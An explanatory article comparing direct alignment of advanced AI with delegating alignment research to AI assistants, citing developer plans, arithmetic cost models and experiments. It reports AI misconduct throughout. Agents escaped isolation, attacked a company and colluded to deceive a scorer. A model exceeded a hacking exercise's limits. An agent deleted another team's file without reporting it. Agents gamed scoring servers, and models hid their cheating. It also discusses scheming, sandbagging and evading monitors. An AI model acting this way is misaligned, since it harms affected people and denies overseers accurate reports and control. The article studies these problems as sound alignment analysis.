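# Using AI research assistants to align advanced AI, compared with aligning it directly

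## The two routes and where the proposal came from

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including where they cannot check its behaviour. The hardest case is advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed leading experts in nearly all intellectual work, including superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Nobody yet knows how to align such systems. In the direct route, people would try to solve the problem themselves. In the assistant route, they would first build an AI trustworthy enough to do alignment research, then have it do much of the remaining work.

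A system can fail without being misaligned. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's thinking, distinguishes mistakes from misalignment by what the system knows. An AI running a power grid makes a mistake if it burns out a transmission line because it didn't know the line needed maintenance. If an AI confidently gives an answer that it knows is wrong, and the answer survives human scrutiny, it is misaligned. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, adds a distinction between goal alignment, which is whether the AI tries to do its assigned task, and value alignment, which is whether it keeps to general principles when instructions conflict or the situation is unfamiliar. Value alignment is harder to secure because no training programme can cover every situation.

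Two kinds of failure matter especially for an AI that does research: reward hacking and scheming. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without doing what its designers wanted it to capture. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a clear case, in which AI agents had to find ways for a strong model to learn from a weak "teacher" model. On the maths problems, one agent found that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. The trick revealed nothing about supervision, and Anthropic disqualified the entry. Worse than reward hacking is scheming, in which the AI covertly and strategically pursues aims its developers did not intend. A scheming AI might sabotage its own research results or hold back its real ability (sandbagging). It would also have reason to behave well whenever it expected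 an inspection.

### Why human judgement stops being enough

Much of today's alignment training depends on people being able to tell good behaviour from bad. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the original model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. If people miss an error, the training rewards it.

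OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) concluded that such methods will not scale to superintelligence, because people will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. The volume of AI output adds to the difficulty. Jan Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's work on the problem, pointed out in an interview with Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that nobody could read everything produced by the equivalent of millions of researchers, let alone give detailed feedback on it. Shah and colleagues see this as a reason to use AI systems in the oversight itself, an approach known as scalable oversight.

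Present systems do not yet pose this difficulty. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) describes current alignment work as "on easy mode" because researchers can still read and understand what the models produce. They rely on this understanding to write training data, review transcripts and judge whether a fix has worked. Once they can no longer follow a model's actions, they will be improving its score on a test they can't inspect or fully trust.

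Some of the weakening has already begun, though. OpenAI mainly checks how its models generalise by monitoring the reasoning they write out before answering. Pachocki reports that the company can rely on this less and less, because the models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down.

### What each route consists of

On the direct route, people work out how to train systems more capable than themselves and how to tell whether the training succeeded. They may use AI to write code or search the literature, but they do not depend on it for ideas or judgement. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this the "humans-only path" (*Can we safely automate alignment research?*).

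In the assistant route, people first align an AI that is roughly as good at research as they are, using methods that still work at that level. They run many copies of it on alignment problems and use the results to align a more capable system, which does the next round of research. Leike told Filan that he would expect the first such researcher to work on aligning its own successor, not superintelligence, and that only later systems would look for something like a formal guarantee.

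Both routes begin with people doing alignment research, because aligning the first assistant is itself alignment research. They differ in how far people must get before AI takes over most of the work. Carlsmith thinks an assistant is much easier to align than superintelligence, though he grants that others dispute this. He also observes that nobody imagines people building superintelligence without help from AI. People usually expect AI to gradually take over capabilities research, the work of making AI systems more able, and he finds it natural to ask the same of alignment research.

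Carlsmith names two fallbacks in case both routes fail. One is never building superintelligence, and the other is enhancing human researchers, for instance by emulating human brains on computers. He doubts there would be time for enhancement unless developers held back AI progress for a long while.

### Levels of assistance

People who disagree about AI research assistants may have different assistants in mind. Ought, a research organisation that built AI tools for reasoning, raised this suspicion in its 2022 project, the *Prize for Alignment Research Tasks*, and asked researchers to write down concrete tasks.

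Most of Ought's own examples describe a tool for single tasks, such as answering a question about a paper, listing ways a plan could fail, or turning an outline into a blog post. A person picks the task and decides what to do with the output. Ought also said that if 70% of alignment research is easy to automate and 30% is beyond the AI, the 30% remains a bottleneck. When AI takes over a share *p* of the work, people finish the whole at most 1/(1 − *p*) times faster, which for 70% is about 3.3 times. Leike told Filan that he was thinking of 99% or 99.9% of tasks, which by the same formula would allow a speed-up of up to 100 or 1,000 times. These are upper limits because they assume that human time is the only constraint and that checking the AI's share takes no time.

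In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, each AI agent carries out a whole cycle of research and repeats it for up to 48 hours. The agent reads a survey of the literature, proposes a training method, describes the method in writing before seeing any results, trains a small model with it and submits that model to a separate evaluator. People chose which failures to fix and which benchmarks defined success.

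OpenAI uses the term "research intern" for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached this level. People still set priorities and judge which results to pursue, and somebody had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

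An AI researcher at the level of top experts would also do the choosing. Carlsmith defines such a researcher as AI labour that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at or above the level of the best human experts. He worries less about whether this ability will exist than about whether developers can get honest work out of it, because he expects that any AI able to escape human control would also be able to do research of this quality.

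Handoff is the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in doing or checking the research. AI systems can reach expert-level ability without a handoff. Carlsmith describes a process in which AI systems do all the research without waiting for approval, while people evaluate the work as it appears and intervene when they find a problem. This could in principle continue even with AI systems well above the human level. It is unclear how long developers would keep it up, since human checks may slow them down relative to rivals that skip them.

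### From a question in 2019 to Superalignment

The idea entered the discussion as one of five scenarios for how AI safety research might lead to a good outcome, which Wei Dai (2019) compared in *AI Safety "Success Stories"*. They ranged from a superhuman AI that takes over the world on humanity's behalf to an AI that merely helps with research. Dai rated the difficulty of making the research assistant safe as low, and thought it would need only a small capability advantage over competing systems and would not require strong global coordination. Dai called these estimates subjective and ended the post by asking whether the assistant was as attractive a stepping stone as it appeared in the table.

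In 2022, Leike, who was then working on alignment at OpenAI, proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment, borrowing the business term for the simplest version of a product that is already useful. He argued that people might not be able to find a complete solution to alignment unaided, but they could aim to build an AI aligned well enough to speed up the research that aligns its successors. It would not have to be smarter than the best experts, because it could work faster than they do and try many ideas in parallel. People would only have to recognise good ideas, which Leike considered easier than coming up with them. Since the field lacked researchers more than projects, such a system would also let an organisation turn computing power into progress. He conceded that the main drawback was that a very similar system might speed up capabilities research even more.

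Ought began collecting tasks that spring, partly because the experts disagreed so widely, and offered $200 to $2,000 for each task it accepted. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, held that getting good alignment research out of early AI systems mattered about as much as doing the research oneself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, replied that a system able to do better alignment research would be dangerous because of that ability.

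In July 2023 OpenAI turned the proposal into a programme. Its new Superalignment team, led by Leike and the company's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, had four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. The team aimed to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. It planned to train the system with AI-assisted oversight and search its behaviour and internal workings for problems. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over the four years.

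The programme lasted less than a year. OpenAI dissolved the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had left. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, the team never received anything close to the promised 20% and management routinely refused its requests for more. One of them said nobody had settled whether the pledge meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or a small amount at first and most of it at the end. These sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to their claims, but Leike wrote publicly on leaving that his team had at times been "struggling for compute".

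The episode shows that a developer can publicly adopt the assistant route and then decline to provide the resources for it. It gives little evidence about whether the method works, because the team never got far enough to try it.

### Where the idea stands in developers' plans

OpenAI kept the proposal after the team ended. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) list an automated AI researcher among the company's three main goals and write that sufficient progress on alignment will need AI systems working alongside its own researchers. OpenAI aims to have this system by March 2028 and notes that it could also do alignment research. The company admits in the same document that it does not yet know how to safely reach AI that fully drives its own improvement.

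Leike now works at Anthropic, where the plan is at least as explicit. *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 Anthropic essay, accepts that a deep understanding of alignment will probably not arrive in time. It recommends running many independent tests for misalignment on models of roughly expert level, retraining the models whenever a test finds a problem, and then delegating safety research to those that pass. The essay expects these tests to become less effective on substantially superhuman systems, so the delegated research has to produce results before then. By August 2026 the company was considering a further step. Its *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* raises the possibility that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, might one day align its stronger successors directly.

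Google DeepMind is less committed to using AI research assistants for alignment. Shah and colleagues do not primarily aim to build an AI that does safety research, though they say their approach could be adapted for that purpose. They also expect AI to take on more safety tasks if progress accelerates.

All three companies build advanced AI, and the assistant route suits them because it lets them continue. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that it is the better route.

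### What the comparison turns on

Whether the assistant route beats the direct one depends partly on what it takes to get a trustworthy assistant. This requires research to align it, evidence that it is neither scheming nor hacking its rewards, and any extra resources an aligned system needs compared with an unaligned one (the alignment tax). It also depends on how much useful work the assistant does, after subtracting its errors and the effort people spend finding them.

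The last is the time available to use it, between the first assistant that contributes substantially and the first AI too capable for existing alignment methods. Carlsmith lists too little time as one of the ways to fail even with an expert-level assistant. This period may be short, since Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says it is plausible that as soon as early 2027 the company's systems could fully automate, or at least dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams, including those that develop AI. If an assistant makes alignment research ten times faster, six months of use produces five years of progress, while two weeks produces less than five months.

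## Whether a research assistant is easier to align than advanced AI

Part of Carlsmith's argument for using AI research assistants does not depend on how hard alignment is. An aligned superintelligence could do everything he asks of an expert-level assistant, so building an adequate assistant cannot be harder than building an aligned superintelligence.

If people could align advanced AI directly, they could also build a research assistant and still do everything they could have done without it. But the assistant route could also work when the direct one wouldn't. People might be able to align a system at the level of the best experts without knowing how to align one far beyond it, and they would still succeed if the assistant and its successors could finish the work. Carlsmith writes that he used to judge the difficulty of alignment by asking how hard it looked for humans alone, and that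 he now thinks this was the wrong question.

The argument is valid, but it concerns only what is possible. If the only trustworthy assistant people know how to build is an aligned superintelligence, the conclusion is still true, but using an assistant makes alignment no easier. The argument also assumes that people can tell when they have succeeded. A developer who wrongly believes an assistant is aligned may build its successor on sabotaged research. The direct route carries a similar risk of misjudging the superintelligence, but the assistant route requires the developer to judge at least one more system correctly.

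Carlsmith expects an assistant to be much easier to align than superintelligence. For that reason, he also thinks that even if both routes would work, the assistant route is likely to be faster and more likely to succeed with the same time, computing power and human labour.

### A test of cost

Laundry illustrates the difference between "no harder" and "less work". Somebody who can build a laundry robot can get the washing done that way, but an ordinary household would do less work by washing by hand. The robot saves work only if there is a great deal of washing to do and its owner doesn't have to redo much of it.

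The same considerations apply to alignment research. Let *a* be the work of aligning the assistant, *R* the research that remains once it exists, and *s* the speed-up it brings. Let *v* be the cost of checking its research, and *D* the cost of the direct route. The assistant route is cheaper when

*a* + *R*/*s* + *v* < *D*.

Here *s* leaves out the time people spend on checking, which would otherwise count twice. Suppose, for illustration, that *D* and *R* are both 1,000 researcher-years, the assistant makes research five times faster, and checking takes 200 researcher-years. If aligning the assistant takes 300, the assistant route takes 300 + 200 + 200 = 700 researcher-years, compared with 1,000 for the direct route. If aligning the assistant takes 800, the total is 1,200, and the direct route takes less work. The two routes take the same amount of work when *a* is 600.

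Speeding up the assistant has diminishing returns. Doubling the speed-up from five to ten saves only 100 researcher-years, because *R*/*s* had already fallen to 200. When *a* is 800 and *v* is 200, they add up to the full 1,000 researcher-years, so no speed-up can make the assistant route take less work than aligning advanced AI directly.

The example so far assumes that work on the assistant is useless for anything else. But a method for detecting deception in an assistant might also help to detect it in a stronger system, so some of *a* would reduce *R*. Each researcher-year taken off *R* saves only a fifth of a researcher-year, because the assistant would have done that work five times faster. The saving is larger if having less research left to do also reduces the effort spent on checking.

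| Work on the assistant (*a*) | Part of it that also reduces *R* | Total if checking stays at 200 | Total if checking shrinks with *R* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | none | 700 | 700 |
| 300 | 300 | 640 | 580 |
| 800 | none | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 800 | 400 | 1,120 | 1,040 |
| 800 | 800 | 1,040 | 880 |

An assistant that takes 800 researcher-years to align is therefore better than the direct route only in the last case, where all the work on it carries over and checking also takes less work. Anyone who defends an assistant that takes a lot of work to align by saying the research is useful anyway has to show that both conditions roughly hold.

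The value of *a* depends on how capable the assistant is. A less capable one might take 100 researcher-years to align, double the speed of research, and need another 100 researcher-years for checking. Its total is 100 + 500 + 100 = 700, the same as for the assistant that was five times faster but took three times the work to align.

The test assumes that both routes succeed. If people cannot align superintelligence unaided, however much effort they make, *D* is infinite and any assistant route that works is better. Carlsmith's logical argument addresses this case, and the arithmetic adds nothing to it. The test also does not account for calendar time or how bad failure would be on either route.

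### Reasons to expect a low cost

Leike's 2022 proposal gives several reasons why *a* might be low. The assistant would not have to outthink the best experts or be fully aligned, and it could be very useful without interacting with the real world or the open internet.

Keeping a research assistant at the level of human experts mainly makes it easier to supervise. Carlsmith expects research at the level of top human experts to be substantially easier to evaluate than research far above it, since experts already judge each other's work. But a model's abilities don't all stop at the same level. An AI whose ideas about alignment are only as good as a leading researcher's may write code or recall the literature far better than any person can. Leike's plan also gets much of its speed from running many copies in parallel. People would then have to supervise something more like a large institute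 than a single researcher, and an institute can do things that none of its members could do alone.

Keeping the assistant away from the world is realistic if its job is to read papers and discuss ideas, but much alignment research requires more than that. Leike himself observed that empirical alignment researchers spend most of their time on the same kind of work as other machine-learning researchers, writing code and running it on powerful computers. An agent that does this work already has some means to act, and only security software keeps it confined.

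That kind of confinement failed in July 2026. Faisal (2026) recounts in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym escaped their offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have stayed isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, where they looked for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. Because the agents were working on a hacking test, the episode is poor evidence of what they would do if asked to study alignment, but it is better evidence of how well isolation works. A developer who counts on isolation to keep *a* low has to include the resources needed for isolation that holds against a skilled attacker.

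Leike also argued that an assistant need not tell people everything it knows, as long as it sometimes tells them something helpful. This is reasonable if the assistant's only fault is withholding information, but it doesn't address an assistant that puts a hidden flaw into an otherwise good safety method. Carlsmith compares the problem to reviewing an employee's code, where a review may be thorough enough to catch accidental bugs but still miss bugs the employee hid on purpose, so it matters whether the employee is likely to be hiding any.

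Work on alignment and work on checking can thus partly replace each other, so reducing *a* lowers the total only if *v* rises by less. Suppose the developer in the example accepts a less trustworthy assistant, and *a* falls from 300 researcher-years to 100. If checking then takes 500 researcher-years instead of 200, the total rises from 700 to 800.

OpenAI was less confident than Leike's list might suggest that a research assistant would be easier to align than advanced AI. In its 2022 alignment plan, it conceded that the least capable models able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous if they were not properly aligned, in which case its own systems would not be much help in solving the problem.

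### Whether a capable researcher would scheme

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that aligning any assistant good enough to help much with alignment research already involves most of the difficulty of aligning advanced AI.

They argue that an AI cannot learn to solve alignment by imitating people who have solved it, because nobody has. To do good research, it has to notice when its thinking is stuck, work out why, change its methods and keep going through obstacles that nobody foresaw. An AI that can reflect on its own thinking like this can also reflect on its aims and on the habits that training gave it. If honesty or deference gets in the way of something it is pursuing, the ability that lets it get round research obstacles may let it get round these habits too. And if its aims differ from those its developers intended, it has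 a reason to hide the difference, because they would otherwise retrain it. On this account, a good enough problem-solver finds scheming as a strategy without anyone training it to scheme.

The subject matter adds to the danger, because an AI doing alignment research has to learn things that an AI trying to evade its overseers would also need to know. Alignment research requires studying how training shapes a model's aims, how developers detect deception and where their methods fail. It may also require understanding human psychology well enough to say what people want and how they make mistakes.

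If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, *a* is close to *D*, so people would have to solve nearly the whole problem before they got any help from the assistant. With *a* at 950 in the example, the assistant's research and all the checking would together have to take less than 50 researcher-years for the assistant route to be less work than the direct one.

Christiano has said that he never found this view compelling and that Yudkowsky had not really explained it. He suspects it assumes that an AI will begin to improve itself explosively before it becomes highly competent at other kinds of research, in which case no assistant would ever be both useful and manageable. Christiano expects self-improvement to become critical at about the time AI systems surpass people at advancing AI, and he gave roughly even odds that this would happen before AI makes progress on alignment. He also points to Yudkowsky's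 record. Yudkowsky once argued against a proposal for safer AI partly on the grounds that getting an AI to understand human language was a very hard problem. Language models came to understand the relevant parts of it well, long before any AI could overpower humanity.

The reply weakens the case for certainty but does not show that the assistant is easy to align. Even odds are not reassuring when one outcome is catastrophic. Christiano agrees that getting an AI to reveal what it really thinks may be hard, and he sees a significant probability that everyone will die because people fail to do it.

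Carlsmith accepts more of the premise that research ability and danger go together, and remarks that a rogue AI would probably have to solve the alignment problem for its own purposes. But an AI that can scheme won't necessarily do so, and he sees three ways to get useful research despite the risk. Scheming might not arise by default in the AIs developers want to use. It might arise, but developers might detect or prevent it. Or they might get safe, expert-level work even from a schemer, an option he calls "quite scary" because it would probably depend on judging the research by its content alone.

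These possibilities involve very different amounts of work. If scheming does not arise by default, *a* consists mostly of dealing with reward hacking and ordinary errors, plus gathering enough evidence to justify believing that the AI isn't scheming. If developers have to detect and remove scheming, *a* includes much of what makes alignment hard. Using a known schemer would keep *a* low but shift the work to *v*. No amount of checking would stop the schemer from sandbagging, and Carlsmith warns that it might meanwhile try to copy itself out of the developer's control or manipulate the people around it.

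The disagreement is about whether research of the necessary quality requires the kind of open-ended reflection that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Some research evidently doesn't. In the work by Chen and colleagues, people chose the failures and the benchmarks, and the agents found training methods that reduced those failures without needing to rethink what alignment is. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that such work is not the hard part. Carlsmith similarly divides alignment research into empirical work, which researchers can test by experiment, and conceptual work, which they can evaluate only by thinking about it. He proposes automating the empirical work first and using it to improve the methods for supervising the conceptual work. The objection therefore doesn't apply to the first stage of his plan, but it will apply later if the conceptual work requires open-ended reflection.

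### Assistants that are general-purpose models

In 2022 OpenAI expected to need only "narrower" systems with human-level ability in the domains that matter for alignment research, and thought these would be easier to align than general-purpose ones. However, the assistants developers now use for research are versions of the same general-purpose models that write software, answer medical questions and search for security flaws.

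This lowers *a* in one respect. Developers pay for these models' abilities, and for some of their alignment, for commercial reasons. As Carlsmith points out, reward hacking and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) spoil capabilities research and ordinary business tasks as well as alignment research, so companies have strong reasons to reduce both. Since developers would spend this money on either route, *a* includes only the extra work needed to make a commercial model trustworthy as an alignment researcher.

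That extra work may still be large, because some failures that are acceptable in a commercial product are unacceptable in alignment research. A developer can restart a training run ruined by an AI's cheating, but Carlsmith warns that there may be no second attempt if the cheating produces a flaw in the argument that a powerful new system is safe to use. He also says developers might train models on tasks with clear numerical scores until their general ability carries over to research that is harder to score. This might work, but it could require more powerful models than a narrower approach would, which would increase the risk of scheming.

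General-purpose models also change the argument about dangerous knowledge. They learn about hacking, psychology and AI training even if nobody asks them to study alignment, so giving up the assistant route would not remove that knowledge. The route does give an AI more access, because alignment research requires it to run experiments on models, read their training code and perhaps examine the monitors that check its own work.

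The evidence therefore includes how a general model behaves when it has broad access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a hacking exercise in which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its usual practice, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs (21%), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

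A test of hacking without safeguards is an unusually bad setting, so the 21% figure does not estimate how often the model would misbehave as a research assistant. But the institute had set limits on the task, and the model exceeded them in about a fifth of the runs. An assistant that investigates how AI systems escape control would sometimes work under similar conditions.

### How well aligned the available assistants are

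The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, provides a direct measure of reward hacking. Gray Swan counts how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks and averages the result over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal's account of the test, cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. When asked to free up space in a shared store of software files, one agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

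The 20 models cheated at very different rates. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, and the four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These estimates are rough. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its rank among models with similar rates is uncertain, but errors of that size could not explain the gap between the lowest and highest rates.

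The lowest of these cheating rates are encouraging for the assistant route, because they show that a developer can make a highly capable general model that rarely cheats on this kind of task. Claude Opus 5, an earlier Anthropic model, cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than three times the rate of Opus 5.5. The high rates show that capable models do not automatically cheat rarely. Developers have to work to achieve low rates, and that work is part of *a*.

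Even a low rate of cheating adds up over a long project. If an assistant cheats on 0.8% of tasks, and each task is independent, the chance that it cheats at least once in 100 tasks is about 55%. At 4.1%, the chance is about 98%. Real research may offer fewer temptations than a test written to detect cheating, and many cheats would do little harm. Still, a developer could not assume that a 100-task project was free of cheating.

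Assuming independence probably makes the estimate too low for teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, some of which could see their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheat was labelled "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated. Most agents still copied the cheat when it was labelled "rejected".

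The habit also carried over to new work. Among agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a fresh problem with no earlier submissions to look at, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, Vaid found that 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Leike's plan depends on many copies building on one another's results, so tests of single agents may miss much of the problem. Developers could limit the spread by keeping agents apart or removing cheats from the shared record, but this would reduce the speed-up somewhat.

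Cheating differs from scheming. AISI uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying that a model intends to deceive, though it warns that more capable models could find unforeseen cheats or put more effort into concealing them. Some concealment already occurs. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models AISI tested on cyber tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. The two problems may also be causally linked. Faisal cites August 2026 research from Anthropic in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to show more serious misalignment. A low cheating rate is therefore modest evidence that a model's aims are good in general, but the model could still be a schemer that recognised the test.

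Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, covers the question of hidden aims and rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's July models as "low". Anthropic thinks the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that its researchers have missed. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, and tests of the models themselves. If the models are misaligned, it expects its monitoring and other safeguards to prevent most of the harm, including when a model quietly does worse work than it could across many tasks, which is a particular concern for research.

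Anthropic also says it could be wrong, because the models might be better at concealment than it believes or might recognise tests more often. In 2022 some optimists argued that language models were becoming useful without any sign of the awareness that deception would require, but by 2026 Anthropic had to allow for such awareness when interpreting its own tests.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the company's case in October. Its reviewers' best guess, given in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, was that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods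 would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. More access might have turned up better or worse evidence of alignment. The review supports the assistant route less than the word "low" suggests, because METR relied mostly on the model being unable to do much harm rather than unwilling to do it. An assistant becomes more useful as its abilities grow, but the reviewers were reassured by the limits of those same abilities.

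Some of those limits already seemed to be weakening. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written in November with much more access to Anthropic's data, again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for the automation of AI research. The effort it took to align the July models may therefore be a poor guide to *a* for the assistants that follow them.

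## What automated alignment research costs and what it has produced

Once a developer trusts an AI assistant, whether it is worth using depends on how much alignment research it does and what that research costs. The most direct evidence comes from two studies by Anthropic's fellows programme, from April and August 2026. In both, teams of AI agents worked on alignment problems for days with little human guidance and outscored the human researchers they were compared with. But every problem came with a numerical score, the people worked under tighter limits than the agents, and the quoted prices leave out some of the main costs.

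### Weak-to-strong supervision

The April study is about supervising a system that has more knowledge than its supervisors. Researchers can study this problem on a small scale by using a weak model in place of people and a stronger one in place of advanced AI. The weak model labels examples, some incorrectly, and the strong model trains on those labels. At worst, the strong model learns to repeat the weak model's mistakes, but ideally it learns the intended task and outperforms the weak model. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this set-up in 2023 and called it weak-to-strong generalisation.

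Anthropic measures success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (result − weak teacher) / (fully supervised student − weak teacher).

Each term is a score on test examples, and the fully supervised student is the same strong model trained on correct labels. Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of the examples right and the fully supervised student gets 80%. A student trained on the teacher's labels that scores 65% has recovered a quarter of the gap, so its PGR is 0.25. At 79%, its PGR is 0.95. A student that scores below its teacher has a negative PGR.

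A method that reliably produced a high PGR would be valuable, because people could train a more capable system well despite their own errors. But these experiments are only a loose analogy for human supervision of advanced AI, because a small language model and a human expert make different kinds of mistakes, and the strong model in the experiments has no known reason to mislead its teacher.

### Nine agents on one problem

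In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion, and their main task was to judge which of two chat responses was better. Each Claude agent worked in an isolated workspace, shared findings and code with the others, and sent its predictions to a separate server that returned a PGR score. The researchers kept the correct labels out of the workspaces.

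Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, or 800 agent-hours. This cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, roughly $22 per agent-hour.

One of the agents' methods corrects the teacher's labels before the strong model trains on them. It first prompts the untrained strong model for a prediction on each example, phrasing the question in several ways. It then estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong about that example, based on the teacher's confidence, the strong model's prediction and whether the two agree. It uses Bayes' rule to combine the teacher's label and the strong model's prediction into a corrected label. The strong model trains on the corrected labels, and the method repeats the correction using the newly trained model's predictions. The method achieved a PGR of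 0.78.

The way people directed the agents still had some influence on the result. When all nine agents started without direction, they soon settled on similar ideas, although they still scored almost three times the human baseline. They did much better when each had a different, deliberately vague starting point. More detailed instructions hurt performance in earlier trials, where agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps did worse than agents that could run a quick, cheap experiment before committing to an idea.

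The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 overstates the agents' advantage over people. The two researchers were tuning known methods to establish a baseline, while the agents could invent new ones and start from the researchers' code. The agents also worked for 800 hours in total, compared with 112 for the researchers if they worked eight-hour days. The study doesn't show what the researchers would have achieved in 800 hours, which is ten weeks of full-time work for each of them.

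The 0.97 may be too high, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and keep whatever happened to do well on the test data. Results on other tasks are a better guide. The researchers applied two methods from the chat task to judging maths answers and computer code, adjusting only the settings. Anthropic reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, still double the human baseline. The other method reached 0.75 on maths but lowered performance on code.

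The result at production scale was weaker still. Wen and colleagues tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training systems, and gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes the effect as having vanished outside the lab. That is fair for the method tested. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as the label-correcting method, which had a PGR of 0.78. The method that scored 0.97, which also carried over best to maths and code, has not been tested at production scale.

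The technical report also suggests why the trial failed. The label-correcting method relies on useful predictions from the untrained strong model, and on Anthropic's production data those predictions were too weak to correct many labels. The method that failed on code depended on something similar. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of getting these predictions from the production model was too crude. They also acknowledge that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they worked with. A developer would therefore have to repeat some of the search, or at least the testing, on every model it wanted to align.

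The agents also gamed the score in ways other than the maths trick for which Anthropic disqualified an entry. Some worked out correct answers from the scoring server's responses. On the coding task, some ran the code to see whether it worked, which bypassed both the teacher and the student. None of the researchers had predicted these hacks, and when they closed one loophole the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

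### Ten alignment failures

In August, Chen and colleagues moved from one problem to ten and made the score harder to game by having their agents submit trained models instead of predictions, without ever seeing the test examples. Wen and Kirchner worked on both studies, so the second extends the first but is not an independent replication. The code for both is public, so other groups can attempt one. The paper's original title included the word "reliably". Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) dropped it when they retitled the paper *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, and limited the claim to failures that benchmarks already measure.

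For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model with two to seven billion parameters. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one high-end graphics processor (GPU). The score was how much of the gap the method closed between the model's result before this training and a perfect result. For example, a method that raises a model's benchmark result from 0.6 to 0.9 out of 1 scores 75%.

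Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the distance closed on each one. A method that closed 80% of the distance on two benchmarks and none of it on the third would score zero, so the agents could not succeed by improving on only the easy tests. The researchers also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions.

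| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Best agent method | Best human idea |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of the goal | 96% | 0% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% | 51% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it processes | 79% | 2% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% | 10% |
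| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its text | 60% | 0% |
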